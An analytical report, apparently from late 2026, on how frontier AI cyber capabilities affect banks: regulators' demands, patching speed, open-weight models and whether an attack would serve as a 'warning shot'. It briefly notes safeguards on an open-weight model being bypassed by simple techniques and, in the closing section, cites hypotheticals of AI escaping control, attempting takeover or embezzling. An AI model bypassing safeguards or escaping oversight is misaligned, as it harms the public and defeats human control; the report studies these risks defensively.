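Eurozone banks had worse access to Anthropic's models. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, describes the rollout in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). Access went mainly to US institutions at first, then to a few other countries, and later to institutions in only some EU member states. Anthropic then withdrew its latest models, citing US export controls that limited them to US nationals. The ESRB adds that the company had to suspend access for every customer to comply, which in effect halted Project Glasswing.

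Eurozone banks still had no access to Mythos in July, when the European Central Bank (ECB) told them to prepare for attacks by models like it, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB gives eurozone banks four months to counter AI cyber threats* (2026). Access has since reopened. Security teams can now apply for three tiers of access from Anthropic, with newer models than Mythos Preview, but there appears to be no public list of the banks in each tier.

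A small bank probably loses less from being shut out than a large one, because it writes little of its own software and benefits mostly when its suppliers find and patch flaws in their products. A large bank may have millions of lines of its own code that no supplier will check.

### What the authorities asked for

US authorities met the heads of big banks in the spring to discuss the danger. But US regulators had still set no formal expectations at the end of May, according to *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026). The International Monetary Fund published papers on the subject in May and June, and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, wrote to the G20, but neither body can give banks orders. In May, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the UK Treasury issued a joint statement.

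The ECB made the most specific demand. On 7 July, Claudia Buch, the chair of its supervisory board, wrote to the chief executives of the banks it directly supervises. Her letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), gave them until 31 October to submit an action plan that set out concrete measures, the resources and deadlines for them, and who was responsible. The ECB directly supervises 110 banks (Euronews, *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats*, 2026), including the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley (Pape, *ECB tells banks*, 2026).

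Buch wanted banks first to patch faster and on a larger scale, especially systems that face the internet. They also had to improve their monitoring and check that their suppliers could cope. The longer-term work included replacing outdated systems, dividing networks so that an intruder can't move around freely, and rehearsing recovery. Buch also told banks to deal "without delay" with weaknesses that supervisors had found before Mythos, including those from a 2024 test of how banks would cope with a cyberattack.

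Banks that ignore the letter face no fine or formal sanction, according to The Next Web's *ECB tells Europe’s big banks to plan for AI cyber threats*, although the ECB may use the plans to rank banks and press the slowest. But *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026), by the law firm Linklaters, explains that the ECB relied on the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law that has applied to financial firms since January 2025. A bank that did nothing about its patching might well be breaking that law, even though ignoring the letter carries no penalty.

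The ESRB published a warning on the same day. It wanted operators of important payment and settlement systems to review and update their defences, and supervisors to make sure those systems were adequately protected, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026). The ESRB can't force anyone to follow its warnings, but it plans to reassess the danger every quarter, according to MFSA's *Frontier AI Models Could Strain Cyber Resilience in the Financial System*.

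Buch's letter went out 91 days after the Mythos announcement. The first US pipeline directive came sooner, 20 days after the Colonial attack, as did Brazil's transfer limit, 67 days after the C&M theft. SWIFT took slightly longer, announcing its security programme almost four months after the Bangladesh Bank theft. European supervisors therefore reacted to a demonstration about as quickly as other authorities had reacted to real losses, but they asked for much less. Brazil's central bank blocked large transfers with immediate effect, while the ECB asked for plans due almost seven months after the Mythos announcement.

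By October, regulators in the United States and Europe were looking more closely at banks' suppliers and at how banks would recover from an attack, according to IBTimes UK's *Regulators Ramp up Scrutiny on Banks* (2026). In November, British regulators issued draft guidance on cybersecurity, which explains how existing rules apply and adds no new ones, according to Shepherd's *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience* (2026). The Bank of England also planned a December exercise in which the authorities would rehearse their response to several AI-enabled incidents at once.

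### Old rules, applied faster

*When machines attack*, a September 2026 paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, finds that financial authorities in many countries are also mostly reinforcing existing rules rather than writing special ones for AI. It argues that banks now have to practise good security faster and more intensively, but that AI hasn't changed what good security consists of.

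There is a good case for this approach. The EU's DORA began to apply more than two years after its adoption in December 2022. If regulators had started drafting a law about Mythos Preview in April, newer models would have overtaken that model long before any bank had to comply. Buch similarly describes AI as a long-term change in the threat rather than a risk tied to a single tool.

But some existing rules can also slow banks down. The ESRB notes that banks have to test and assess changes to their systems before making them, which delays patches. Flaws stay open during the tests, but installing a patch untested could shut down a bank's own payments. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world, and the ESRB cites estimates that the outage cost the 500 largest US companies more than $5 billion.

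Buch's letter recommends procedures that allow rapid fixes without making systems unstable, but it doesn't say how much testing a bank may skip. A manager who expects to be blamed for an outage may keep testing as before, so banks would probably patch faster if the ECB said which tests could wait until after an emergency patch.

### More flaws to fix

Software makers and researchers did respond to the new models on a large scale. By early June, the first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, about 200 per partner. Monthly security fixes in the Firefox web browser rose sixfold. Across all software, published critical flaws rose from 10 a day to almost 20.

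These patches harden the software at the source, but customers still have to install them. Most copies of Firefox update automatically, but a bank's payment server doesn't, so each extra patch for it means more work for the bank's staff.

A bank could truthfully announce a record number of fixes while becoming easier to break into. Suppose it used to face 20 new critical flaws a month in its own systems and fixed them all. It now faces 40 a month and has hired enough people to fix 35. That is 75% more fixes than before, but the backlog grows by five a month. After a year, the bank has 60 critical flaws open.

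Banks also depend on suppliers to write the patches. The ESRB warns that some suppliers may be slow to use AI for this, and that many open-source projects can't issue updates as fast as people now find flaws. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source work, but offered Glasswing partners up to $100 million in usage credits for Mythos Preview. Finding flaws may therefore have received more support than fixing them, although partners can use the credits for both.

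In early December, European authorities heard calls to act on poor patching by big technology companies, according to *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026). The ECB holds banks fully accountable for risks from services they outsource, but even a large bank may have little influence over a company the size of Microsoft. The ECB says outside suppliers were involved in about 20% of major cyber incidents at eurozone banks, according to *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026).

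### What banks did

HSBC made the most dramatic public change of priorities of any bank. In early December its chief information officer, Stuart Riley, told staff in a memo that the bank was redirecting "all technology effort for the remainder of the year" to withstanding cyberattacks. *HSBC Puts Entire Tech Workforce on Cyber Defence Duty* (Quinn, 2026) reports that the bank paused all non-mandatory changes to its systems. Riley said no particular incident had prompted the decision, according to *HSBC Puts Nonmandatory System Changes on Hold for Cybersecurity Push* (EconoTimes, 2026).

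HSBC stopped other work to strengthen its defences before anyone had attacked it, as people who believe in fast hardening would hope. But it did so eight months after the Mythos announcement and two months after the Korean breaches, so the April demonstration alone can't explain the decision. The pause also covers only about four weeks, and many banks freeze non-essential changes around the end of the year anyway. Extending it far into 2027 might delay projects that replace old systems, which Buch counts among the longer-term defences.

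Other banks have said little about what they are doing. Charlie Nunn, the chief executive of Lloyds, told Reuters that the bank had found no immediate security concerns from recent advances in AI-assisted mathematics. His statement was about encryption and did not cover the faster discovery of software flaws.

The October action plans should provide more evidence, but the ECB has not yet published findings from them. On 7 December Buch said the ECB was still reviewing the plans and would share its findings and examples of good practice, according to Data Governance Signal's *ECB reviews significant banks' action plans on cyber threats*. Even a full summary would mostly describe what banks intend to do, which is weaker evidence than SWIFT's attestations were.

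The ECB gave banks more time for the urgent work by postponing its yearly questionnaire on their technology risks from September 2026 to February 2027. The delay was reasonable because the people who fill in the questionnaire are often the ones who understand the systems, but it left supervisors without a regular source of comparable data on every bank that autumn.

In its annual review, the ECB found cyber and technology weaknesses at 92% of lenders and gave nearly three-quarters of them poor scores, according to Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*. The scores are more worrying than the 92%, which could include banks with only a minor problem. The review probably reflects conditions largely from before the October deadline, so it shows how much hardening the banks still had to do. Next year's review will be a better guide to whether they did it.

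South Korean inspectors found deficiencies at almost a quarter of firms six months after Anthropic had shown how AI could exploit such weaknesses. The Korean and European percentages aren't comparable, because the regulators examined different things in different kinds of firms.

### Who can afford it

Preparing costs small institutions the most relative to their revenue. The ESRB explains that some of the expense is fixed, including licences for defensive tools, specialist staff and dealings with regulators. If these cost €2 million a year, they would take 0.01% of revenue at a bank that brings in €20 billion a year, but 4% at one that brings in €50 million. Small banks also have to compete with large ones for the same few specialists.

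The ESRB suggests that institutions could share some of this work by extending existing industry schemes to cover the new models. For example, fifty small banks could hire one team to test the software they have in common. A bank gains less from finding a flaw than the financial system does, and sharing the cost among the banks that benefit would reduce this problem. Shared testing would help less with weaknesses in how each bank has set up its own network.

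Almost none of the ECB's demands reach such banks directly, because the letter went only to the 110 institutions it supervises itself. National authorities supervise the eurozone's smaller banks. DORA applies to many of these banks, but they didn't have to submit a plan to the ECB by October. If attackers look for the weakest institutions, the most detailed official response of 2026 went to the banks that probably needed it least.

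### A warning about encryption

Banks received a different kind of warning at the start of December. AI developers had told the US government about weaknesses in some current cryptographic systems, and the National Security Agency called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers that could one day break older encryption. US security authorities then stressed that the advances did not present an immediate, widespread threat, according to Quinn (2026), in *Banks Face Multibillion-Dollar Cyber Overhaul*.

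On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement about the weaknesses their models had found. They, too, said there was no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

Banks use encryption to protect customer data, payments and messages to other banks, so a serious break would affect all of them at once. It would also be hard to fix with an ordinary patch, because banks would have to find every place they use the old methods, including in suppliers' equipment and software, and replace them without interrupting service. Equifax could not find one vulnerable program in its own systems in 2017, and this search would be far larger.

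Waiting for an attack before changing encryption would be especially harmful, because an intruder can copy encrypted records today and keep them until someone works out how to read them. A bank that changes its encryption after the first successful attack can protect its future messages but not records already stolen.

The first reactions came within days. On 2 December, according to Quinn, a British council on systemic resilience brought together the Treasury, the National Cyber Security Centre and senior bankers. The ECB was reportedly preparing to urge large eurozone banks to switch sooner. It had already told them in July that the work "must start now" and promised a separate letter on quantum computing, so the December warning may have hastened a step that was coming anyway.

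Britain's National Cyber Security Centre kept its timetable unchanged, repeating its advice that organisations should finish planning by 2028, upgrade their most important systems by 2031 and complete the move by 2035. These dates are recommendations, not legal deadlines. Martin Moloney, deputy secretary general of the Financial Stability Board, acknowledged that regulators were finding it hard to design suitable measures. Coordinating them is even harder because countries have different national security priorities.

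Banks may have to spend billions of dollars earlier than they expected. Most would have had to make the change eventually, so the warning affects the timing of the spending more than the total. But a bank that moves a project from 2030 to 2027 needs the staff in 2027, when it may also be trying to install twice as many patches.

Anthropic and OpenAI have good reason not to publish a method of attack, but without the details a bank can't tell which of its systems are most at risk, which makes it harder to decide where to begin. It can still list where it uses each kind of encryption, which is useful whatever the weakness turns out to be. Switching to newer encryption methods will help only if they don't have the same weakness. The National Security Agency's advice implies that it considers the newer methods safer.

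### Are banks harder to attack?

There is no public evidence yet that banks are more secure, and the most recent British figures could suggest they are less so. Financial firms reported more cyber incidents to the FCA in October 2026 than in any other month of the previous year and a half, 52% above the earlier peak in May 2025. It was the second-highest monthly total in five years (Woollacott, 2026, *Open second bank account to protect against cyber attacks, AI minister says*).

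That total doesn't show that defences got worse, because attackers may have tried more often, firms may have noticed more attempts, or nervous managers may have reported incidents they would once have ignored. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain's banks were among the best protected in the world, but also advised people to open a second account in case an attack cut them off from their money. The advice makes sense because even a well-defended bank can lose service, but a second account helps only if the two banks don't fail at the same time.

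Most of the information that has become public in 2026 is about the efforts banks and regulators have made. The table lists each kind of effort beside data that would show whether it worked.

| Public sign of a response | What it measures | What would show a result |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 flaws found by Glasswing partners | How hard people are searching | The share of those flaws that banks have removed from their own systems |
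| Action plans from 110 banks | What banks intend to do | How much of the work they finished on time, as checked by outsiders |
| HSBC's freeze on other projects | Where staff spend their time | Its backlog of serious flaws before and after |
| Letters and guidance from regulators | What supervisors expect | Changes at the slowest tenth of banks |
| Incidents reported to the FCA | Attacks that firms noticed and reported | Attempts and successful break-ins, counted the same way each year |

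Patching times would be the easiest of these to collect. The figures would have to include flaws that are still unpatched and separate internet-facing systems from the rest, since Buch asked banks to start with the internet-facing ones.

A more direct method would be for supervisors to have testers attack a sample of banks with AI each year, with the banks' permission. Testers would need to use both the original model, to see whether defences had improved, and the newest one, to see whether they had improved enough to keep up with better models. Suppose that a 2026 model gets into 60 of 100 banks the first time and 30 of them a year later. The banks have hardened, but if the best model of 2027 gets into 70 of them, they are still easier to break into than they were in 2026.

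Some EU countries had access to Mythos for a time and others did not, which could also help show whether giving banks such tools makes a difference. If a country's access had little to do with how secure its banks already were, researchers could compare similar banks in the two groups before and after access was given. The effect may be too small to detect, because Anthropic soon withdrew the access. The ECB is better placed to find out, because it could use its February questionnaire to ask every bank it supervises when the bank first used an AI model to search for flaws, how many it found, and how many are still unfixed.

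## Does AI leave defenders enough time to respond?

After a flaw is discovered or disclosed, AI can shorten both the time until attackers use it and the time until institutions have removed it from their systems. A bank can therefore fix flaws faster than it did last year and still be in more danger if attackers have sped up by more.

### How soon attackers use a flaw

The security company VulnCheck keeps a list of exploited flaws that is longer than CISA's KEV catalogue. It added 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, and attackers had used 23% of them on or before the day the flaw was published (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). The share was 24% in 2024 and 29% in 2025 (Garrity, *State of Exploitation 2026*), so it has not risen steadily. But the median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first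 half of 2026.

These shares come from the counts in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

| First evidence of an attack | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29% | 23% |
| 1–31 days after | 9% | 15% |
| 32–365 days after | 26% | 32% |
| More than a year after | 36% | 30% |

Attackers had used 38% of the flaws within a month of publication in 2025 and 39% in 2026, so the median seems to have fallen largely because fewer of the flaws were old. But the timing within that first month shifted. In half of 2026, attackers started using 75 flaws between one and 31 days after publication, compared with 80 in the whole of 2025. That is consistent with attackers building more exploits from published patches, though half a year is too short to establish a trend.

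Other counts look worse for defenders. Rapid7 (2026) found that attackers used 146 newly disclosed serious flaws in 2025, up from 71 the year before. In Mandiant's cases, the first attack came an average of a week before the patch. But attackers never use most flaws. VulnCheck added only about 14 flaws to its list of exploited ones for every 1,000 newly published, although a bank can't know in advance which ones attackers will use.

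In October 2026, defenders had very little time to respond to PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws that let outsiders run code on servers that use PHP, the programming language behind WordPress and many other web platforms. AI had discovered the flaws, according to Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* (2026). Someone leaked the details before the planned disclosure, as Alspach reported in *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026). The first attacks came on 17 October, four days before the patches, and mass attempts began shortly after the patches came out, according to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026).

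CISA confirmed the attacks on 26 October, 12 days after the first one, and gave federal agencies until 29 October to respond (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*). Even with an early start, attackers can do limited damage. The mass break-ins that researchers feared had not appeared by 27 October (Alspach, 2026, *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*).

### When the patch reveals the flaw

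A patch helps attackers as well as defenders, because anyone who compares the old code with the new can find the flaw it fixed. Turning that knowledge into an exploit used to take scarce expertise. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security patches, and the model built working exploits from eight of them by itself. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. Each attack turned limited access to a computer into full control.

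Criminals don't need Mythos Preview to exploit recently fixed flaws. Open-source developers often publish corrected code before the update reaches users. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (2026), Ament, Edelman and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3, a downloadable Chinese model, could exploit that gap. It built exploits for six Firefox releases at about $1,000 each. The exploits let an attacker copy files from a user's computer if the user visited a web page. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert points out that a criminal would still have to set up such a page and carry out the rest of the attack.

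### How fast would banks have to patch?

Suppose attackers can use a new flaw widely five days after its disclosure. If the 43-day median in Verizon's data is used as a half-life, the formula for the remediation curve gives

share left after 5 days = 2^(−5/43) ≈ 92%

If attackers need only one day, about 98% of systems are still open. To leave just 10% open after five days, the half-life would have to be

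h = 5 ÷ log₂(10) ≈ 1.5 days

or about 29 times shorter than it is now. If attackers need only one day, it would have to be about seven hours.

Organisations have patched that fast before. After Heartbleed, the share of popular websites that were vulnerable at first halved in one to two days, but progress soon slowed. Garrity reports that a new directive from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recommends fixing the most dangerous flaws within as little as three days. With a 43-day half-life, 95% of vulnerable systems would still be unpatched at that deadline.

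Real remediation does not follow an exponential curve, so these figures are approximate. Qualys' customers closed 32% of instances in the first week, whereas a 43-day half-life implies 11%. But the 43-day median covers only completed fixes, so the curve overstates how many instances are closed later.

Attackers can't directly reach every unpatched system either. If 92 of a bank's 100 servers are unpatched but only ten of those are reachable from the internet, an outsider can attack only those ten directly. The other 82 are safer, but an intruder who gets into one of the ten may then reach them.

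### Attacks on many banks at once

A bank can learn from an attack on another bank only if that attack comes first. In a hypothetical case, 100 banks use the same gateway, which has a previously unknown flaw. The first attack reveals the flaw, the gateway's maker issues a patch that day, and the other banks start installing it. The thieves try each bank once, in random order, and succeed if it hasn't installed the patch. The half-life formula then gives the expected number of victims.

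| Time between attacks | Victims if the half-life is 43 days | Victims if it is 1.5 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 3 | 1 |
| 10 days | 7 | 1 |
| 1 day | 50 | 3 |
| None | 100 | 100 |

If the thieves spend a month on each bank, even slow patching saves almost every bank. If they spend a day on each, faster patching saves 47 more banks. If they attack all the banks at once, patching speed makes no difference, because no bank can learn from an earlier attack on another.

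A shortage of labour has usually slowed criminals down. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that the number of attacks was limited by the supply of skilled attackers, since vulnerable companies were plentiful. Attackers could either tailor their work to a few rich targets or send the same crude attack to thousands. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, expect AI agents to remove the need to choose by tailoring attacks to thousands of targets at once. Agents could also enter each bank through a different weakness, so even a bank that had been warned might not know what to fix.

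Thieves who want money still face other limits. They need accounts to receive it and people to launder it. A hundred large thefts in one day might also lead banks to halt payments everywhere. Attackers who want to copy data or shut systems down don't face these limits.

A shared supplier lets attackers reach many banks with a single break-in. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) analyses a related case, in which many AI agents share one underlying model. The two Federal Reserve researchers, writing in a personal capacity, show that this makes the model a more attractive target if the attacker's gain grows with the number of users but the cost of the attack doesn't. Each user then spends too little on prevention, like the connected banks in Kunreuther and Heal's model.

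Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot replace prevention when the harm is irreversible. This follows from their assumption that nobody can intercept the harmful action in time, and their numerical examples are only illustrative. Defenders often have a chance to recover a payment after the order has gone through. In the Bangladesh Bank theft, for example, a bank in Sri Lanka returned $20 million.

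### Can defenders find the flaws first?

Software makers can search their own code for flaws before attackers do, then fix them for every user. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits more capable models and better techniques for directing them and filtering out false reports. In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla argues that defenders can now win "decisively". Until recently, makers of well-defended software aimed only to make exploits expensive, because eliminating them seemed unrealistic.

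A 2019 theoretical analysis by Garfinkel and Dafoe, summarised by Murphy and Stone, found that extra investment by both sides helps attackers when overall investment is low and defenders when it is high. Defenders benefit at high investment because software that doesn't change contains a limited number of flaws, so they can find nearly all of them if they search hard enough.

A simple model shows how this works. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and that attackers and defenders each have a chance s of finding any one of them, independently of each other. Defenders fix a share f of the flaws they find before attackers can use them. The number that attackers can use is then

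usable flaws = 100 × s × (1 − f × s)

| Chance of finding each flaw (s) | Defenders fix all they find (f = 1) | Defenders fix half (f = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 38 |
| 90% | 9 | 50 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

If defenders fix everything they find, better AI makes software more dangerous at first and then much safer, but if they fix only half, each improvement in AI leaves attackers with more usable flaws. Mozilla's optimism is therefore more justified for a browser that updates itself than for a bank with hundreds of old servers.

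The model may be too pessimistic in one respect. If attackers and defenders use the same AI model, they will tend to find the same flaws, which gives an advantage to whoever searches first.

So far, attackers have made little visible use of the flaws that AI has uncovered. Garrity found evidence of attacks on 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%, about the same as the rate for all flaws. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings from its own search. Of these, 126 had been published as flaws, and attackers had used one of the 126. Garrity concludes that the effect has been "real but modest" and that giving defenders access to frontier models is more likely to help them than to help attackers.

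These figures cover only the first half of 2026, before criminals could download a model close to Mythos Preview. The gap between 23,019 findings and 126 published flaws is also hard to interpret, because some findings may be duplicates or mistakes while others may be real flaws that still have no patch.

Automated patching would help banks keep up with these discoveries. AI could look for every copy of a vulnerable program, which Equifax failed to do in 2017, and run the tests a bank requires before it installs a patch. But an automatic system could also install a bad patch everywhere, as happened with CrowdStrike's update in 2024. A bank could reduce this risk by patching a tenth of its machines first and waiting a few hours before patching the rest, which would still be far faster than a 43-day half-life.

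### A head start of about six months

AI companies can give defenders time by restricting who may use their strongest models, but only until attackers can download an open-weight model of similar ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) compared models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, which combines several tests. In October 2026 the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

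Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They caution that some scores rest on only a few tests. In July, AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for earlier models. In December, it judged that the gap had broadly held.

The release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 provides a check on these estimates. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the downloadable version for two weeks while it tested safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic's researchers treat GLM-5.3 as similarly capable to Mythos Preview and found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards at least 64% of the time (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*,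 2026). On that view, defenders had a little under five months before a comparable model could be downloaded. But GLM-5.3 scored slightly below Mythos Preview's 165 on Epoch AI's index. If the first real match was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which became downloadable in November, defenders had about seven months.

Some kinds of hardening fit into that time and others don't.

| Response | Time taken | Possible in six to seven months? |
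|---|---|---|
| Brazil's limit on Pix transfers | 67 days after the first theft | Yes |
| Patching known exploited flaws, in Qualys' 2025 data | 87% of instances closed after six months | Mostly |
| Removing Log4Shell, in Tenable's data | Vulnerable share fell from 10% to 2.5% in about ten months | Partly |
| The ECB's response to Mythos Preview | Plans due after almost seven months | Only the plans |
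| Full compliance with SWIFT's first controls | Almost 35 months | No |

Defenders can't spend the whole head start installing patches, because somebody first has to find each flaw and write the fix. If that takes three months, a supplier's customers have about three and a half months left. On Qualys' curve, nearly a fifth of instances would still be unpatched by the end of that time. Publishing the fix can also cut the remaining time from months to days, because attackers can work backwards from the patch to find the flaw.

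The head start also helps only institutions that can use the restricted model, or whose suppliers can. Access can end suddenly, as it did when Anthropic withdrew its latest models in June 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) suggests open-weight models as one safeguard against losing access. These models can let a bank continue its own search for flaws, but criminals can download them as soon as banks can. State-backed attackers may not have to wait for open-weight models, since the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign used Anthropic's own service.

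Lambert doubts that the restrictions made much difference. In early autumn 2026, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been open-weight in April, because little seemed to have changed in the month after GLM-5.3 became downloadable. At the end of October, after PHP2Shell and a series of other serious disclosures, Lambert largely stood by this view, though nervously, and expected an expensive period of adjustment for the software industry.

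The lack of visible disasters counts against the most alarming predictions. But by September defenders had had several months to find and fix flaws using Mythos Preview, so that fairly calm month doesn't show what would have happened without the head start. Some intrusions from September also may not have been discovered or disclosed yet.

### Who gets left behind

Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge organisations" for those that rely on old software, understaff their security teams and patch slowly. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. In the same survey, 40% had adopted two-step login, and 19% had trained any staff in cybersecurity during the previous year.

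This neglect may have made financial sense while attackers had better things to do. For a criminal, an attack is worthwhile if

chance of success × amount stolen > cost of the attempt

Suppose an attempt has a 20% chance of success. If it costs $10,000, the victim has to be worth more than $50,000 to the attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. At that cost, the victim only has to be worth more than $840, so even a small company can be worth attacking.

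Murphy and Stone expect organisations with lagging defences to invest more only after suffering substantial damage. They also argue that matching today's best-defended companies won't be enough, because attackers will be faster by then.

Basic security still helps. Woodward and Rogoyski note that AI-run campaigns have so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. AISI's Zero Energy results suggest that the best models can now defeat much better defences, but an attacker who can choose among thousands of targets has little reason to start with the well-defended ones.

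Small banks are probably better protected than the average British business because supervisors set rules for them. Some may also be safer than larger banks if they buy most of their technology from a competent supplier, which can patch hundreds of customers' systems in one night. A medium-sized bank that maintains its own old programs has to patch them itself. The small bank loses this advantage if attackers break into the supplier.

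### What would favour defence?

Giving suppliers early access to the strongest models would probably protect more small banks than giving that access to a few large banks, because each fix could reach all of a supplier's customers. But suppliers would need to deliver patches almost as soon as they publish them, because the Firefox experiments show that even a short delay can be very useful to an attacker.

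None of this would stop a simultaneous attack through a flaw that defenders haven't found. Banks would need protections that work whatever the flaw is, such as divided networks and separate backups. They could also hold large, unusual payments for a day. In the example of 100 banks attacked at once, faster patching protected none of them, but a one-day hold would give every bank a chance to notice the break-in and cancel the payments. Holds would delay some customers' urgent payments, though, and would do nothing to protect stolen data.

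## Would an AI-enabled attack on finance work as a warning shot?

Payment holds, divided networks and separate backups all cost money before a bank can show what they prevented. An attack that caused widespread alarm but no ruinous losses might make these defenses easier to fund. The idea that such warning shots prompt action comes from writing about a different danger, AI systems that escape human control, and people in that field have disputed it since at least 2017.

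### Where the idea comes from

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, draws on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. When students were in groups of three, at least one responded in only three of the eight groups. If each student had responded independently at the same rate as those who were alone, at least one would have done so in 98% of groups. Students in the other five groups carried on even when the smoke made them cough.

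Yudkowsky explains that each student tried to look calm while checking whether the others were worried, so the students reassured one another. A fire alarm solves this problem. It is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. Yudkowsky argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, will never have such an alarm, because people will always be able to dispute the signs that it is close.

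Bank managers can also hesitate to act on a danger that rival banks ignore, because an executive who halts other projects to address it may look foolish. A large public attack would make the same decision look prudent. An $80 million loss is also harder to dispute than a forecast that AGI is five years away.

Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, defined a warning shot narrowly, as an event that changes the minds of more than half of the relevant people, such as officials and AI researchers, who had dismissed the risk that AI could destroy humanity. An example would be an AI that tried to take over the world but got only as far as North Korea. Kokotajlo doubted that such an event would happen, because few systems would be capable enough to frighten people yet too weak to succeed, and those few would probably wait.

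A commenter on Kokotajlo's question objected that even COVID-19 would probably not count as a warning about pandemics by this standard. The commenter expected many smaller failures, including AI employees that embezzle funds, and thought these would convince most people that there was a serious problem.

Kokotajlo's definition also counts an event as a warning shot only if it changes minds. Warning shots then can't fail, and the question becomes how many disasters turn into warning shots. It is more useful to leave success out of the definition and then ask how often warning shots change minds.

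Soares (2022), in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, treated COVID-19 as a practice run for an AI warning shot. Some laboratories do gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Soares thought this should be far easier to stop than AI development, because few researchers do it and no large industry depends on it. Yet after a pandemic that killed tens of millions of people, governments were still not close to banning it worldwide.

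Commenters replied that COVID-19 was only one case and that governments had sometimes responded well to a threat, even before it did any harm. They mentioned asteroid tracking, the US programme to secure Soviet weapons, and the Y2K bug, which could have made old software misread dates in the year 2000. Y2K is the closest to bank security, since organisations had to find and fix a flaw across their old systems. But they had a fixed deadline, whereas banks don't know when an attack will come. A defender of Soares answered that AGI was a much harder problem than any of these. That may be true, but hardening a bank isn't much harder than they were, so the failure to ban gain-of-function research is weaker evidence about banks than about AI.

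*Yes, AI Research Will Be Substantially Curtailed If a Lab Causes a Major Disaster* argues the opposite, using the 1979 meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as its example. The meltdown caused no confirmed deaths, but the post says it led to US regulation so strict that new plants were no longer worth building. The post also argues that the public reacts more strongly to disasters it can blame on an industry than to natural ones. One commenter agreed about large disasters but thought that small ones, which are more likely, would not have this effect.

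After an attack on a bank, people could blame the thieves, the bank, the maker of the flawed software or the company that built the AI. The AI company would be the obvious culprit if its own agent had escaped from a test, but it would be much harder to blame if criminals had downloaded an open-weight model and removed its safeguards.

More recent writing focuses less on the event itself than on what people believe beforehand. Elmore (2025), in *The Myth of AI "Warning Shots" as Cavalry*, imagines an AI that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad software update, and by the time investigators find the true cause, the public has lost interest. Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. An attack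 on a bank meets the last condition fairly well, because the next step is often to install a patch or cancel stolen passwords.

*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026) turns these doubts into a checklist and applies it to AI-enabled attacks on essential services, including finance. The event has to be likely, early enough to leave time for a response, sudden, surprising and deeply felt. People must blame AI and turn against its further development, and a workable policy must be ready. The post concludes that there may never be a warning shot that meets all these conditions.

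### What disasters do to politics

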